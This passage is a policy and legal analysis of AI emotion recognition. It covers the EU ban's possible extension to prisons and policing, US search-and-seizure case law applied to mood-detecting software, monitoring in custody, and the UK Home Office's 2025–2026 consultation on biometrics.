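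A microphone on a prison wing picks up both staff and prisoners. The Commission faced a similar problem with call centres, which may analyse customers' voices for emotion but not those of their staff. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, anyone who uses such a system needs safeguards against detecting workers' emotions. A prison would need the same safeguards or have to show that it needs the microphone for safety. The ban might also protect prisoners while they work in a prison workshop or attend a class, though that is untested.

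The official reasons for the ban make it hard to defend limiting it to work and education. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 44* lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, much the same faults that Barrett and colleagues found in the link between faces and emotions. It also cites the imbalance of power in those settings. That imbalance is greater in a prison, because prisoners, unlike employees, cannot leave.

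However, extending the workplace ban to prisons might change less than it seems. If the safety exception came with it, a prison could still argue for a microphone meant to stop assaults, although a log like Moose Lake's would make that harder. The ban would mainly prevent uses like scoring a prisoner's mood for a disciplinary hearing.

### The dispute over a ban in policing

In a 2021 joint opinion, the EU's data protection regulators called for a general ban on using AI to infer emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to ban it in policing, border control, workplaces and education. National governments did not accept a ban this broad, and policing fell under the high-risk rules instead.

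Supporters of a ban argue that safeguards can't make an inference reliable if it has no sound basis. An officer who reviews an alert about "hostility" has no record of the person's feelings to check it against. Supporters also fear that people will behave differently at a protest if a camera might score their anger. *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, argues for prohibiting such technology in British policing.

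The Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* opposes an outright ban. It accepts that a ban might help protect fundamental rights but expects that it would also curtail useful innovation. It discusses a plan that police in Lucknow, India, announced in 2021 for cameras that would detect distress in women's faces and alert officers. The plan shows why people disagree, since a woman being harassed might want the police to come, but one who has just had bad news by phone would not.

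The EU could ban emotion recognition in policing and still let the police use software to detect a fight, a fall or a failing pulse. Opponents of a ban could therefore keep much of what they want, which weakens the argument that a ban would hold back innovation, at least until someone shows that inferring a mood adds something useful. Suicide prevention is the hardest case, because inferring suicidal intent would count as emotion recognition and a correct alert could save a life. Even there, software could report that someone has been pacing on a bridge and let whoever goes to talk to them judge their intent.

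### Suspicion and searches in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a police officer may briefly stop someone if specific facts give the officer reasonable suspicion of a crime. To frisk the person, the officer also needs reasonable suspicion that they are armed and dangerous. An arrest or a full search normally requires probable cause, a higher standard.

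An inferred mood is weak evidence for any of these, because being angry is not a crime. Courts give some weight to how people behave. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld the stop of a man who ran from the police in an area known for drug dealing. A mood score might add a little to other facts, such as a threat and a visible weapon, but those facts would probably justify a stop without it.

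The closest legal comparison to an emotion detector may be a drug-sniffing dog. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can establish probable cause if the dog has proved reliable in controlled tests, though the defendant can challenge that evidence. The Court trusted such tests more than field records, partly because nobody usually learns about the drugs a dog has missed. A prosecutor who relied on an emotion detector would need similar tests. Even a reliable detector would show only agitation or distress, which, unlike possessing illegal drugs, is not a crime.

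In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car after a gunshot sensor alert, but the police also had emergency calls, and the car was leaving the scene. The court did not decide whether the alert alone would have been enough. A shout is much weaker evidence of a crime than a gunshot. The Supreme Court has avoided attaching percentages to these standards, but a detector with a precision of 1.8%, as in the earlier example, would almost certainly fall short.

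The score may also influence an officer without appearing in the case. An officer who has just received an alert about hostility may sincerely report that a man "appeared agitated". Unless the police disclose the alert, the defence can't challenge the software behind it.

In *Case v. Montana* (2026), the Supreme Court held that police entering a home to help someone need an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a person inside needs emergency aid, but not probable cause. A man's former girlfriend had reported that he was threatening suicide and that she had heard what might have been a shot. Officers went in, and one shot and wounded him. Under this standard, police could probably enter based on a texter's statement about an overdose, passed on by a crisis line, but probably not based on a risk score alone.

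### Monitoring in American custody

Prisoners have far less protection. Under *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984), they have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their cells, so guards can search a cell without suspicion and don't need a mood score to justify it. The Supreme Court held in *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015) that attaching a tracking device to someone's body without consent is a search. But the Constitution prohibits only unreasonable searches, and courts usually defer to jails on security.

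A prisoner may have a stronger claim if staff ignored an alert. *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) makes prison officials liable if they know of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregard it. Proving what an official knew is often hard, but a record that an officer read a wristband alert and did nothing would help.

No federal statute seems to specifically address inferring emotions or biometric monitoring in custody, and the best-known state privacy laws do little for prisoners. Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act covers face scans and voiceprints but not pulse readings, and it exempts government agencies and contractors working for them. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health readings but has a similar exemption. HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, applies to many jail health services but lets them share information that the jail needs for health, safety or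 security. The federal rules against prison rape restrict who can watch prisoners undress, but that restriction doesn't affect monitoring by wristband. The strictest limits on a supplier's use of the data may be those a county writes into its contract.

### The British plan

In December 2025, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, asked the public for views on police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The second question in its paper, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), is whether new rules should apply to "inferential" technology, which analyses the body and its movements to infer a person's emotions or actions. One example is software that alerts a police station when somebody repeatedly paces at a known suicide hotspot.

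The British category is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it includes detecting that someone has collapsed or is injured. But it still appears to leave out text, so it would not cover a crisis line's classifier or a chatbot company's decision to report a user.

*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) calls for more specific law on when the police can use inferential technology. It describes emotional AI as high-risk because it can reveal sensitive information through "highly contested forms of analysis". The data protection regulator (ICO) also commissioned a survey in which 40% of people were uncomfortable with technology predicting their emotional state. Existing law already requires police use of personal data to be necessary, proportionate and accurate, but it isn't clear from those principles whether a police force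 can scan a crowd for anger.

The Home Office received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). It published its decision on 4 November 2026. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" and an independent body to enforce standards. This body could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules, according to the accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

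That announcement promises oversight of "current and future technologies" but doesn't mention emotions. The legislation, the Police Reform Bill, will have to define which technologies it covers. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked who would decide whether each technology works and is acceptable. That will be harder to decide for emotion detectors than for face matching, whose results a tester can check against the person's known identity.
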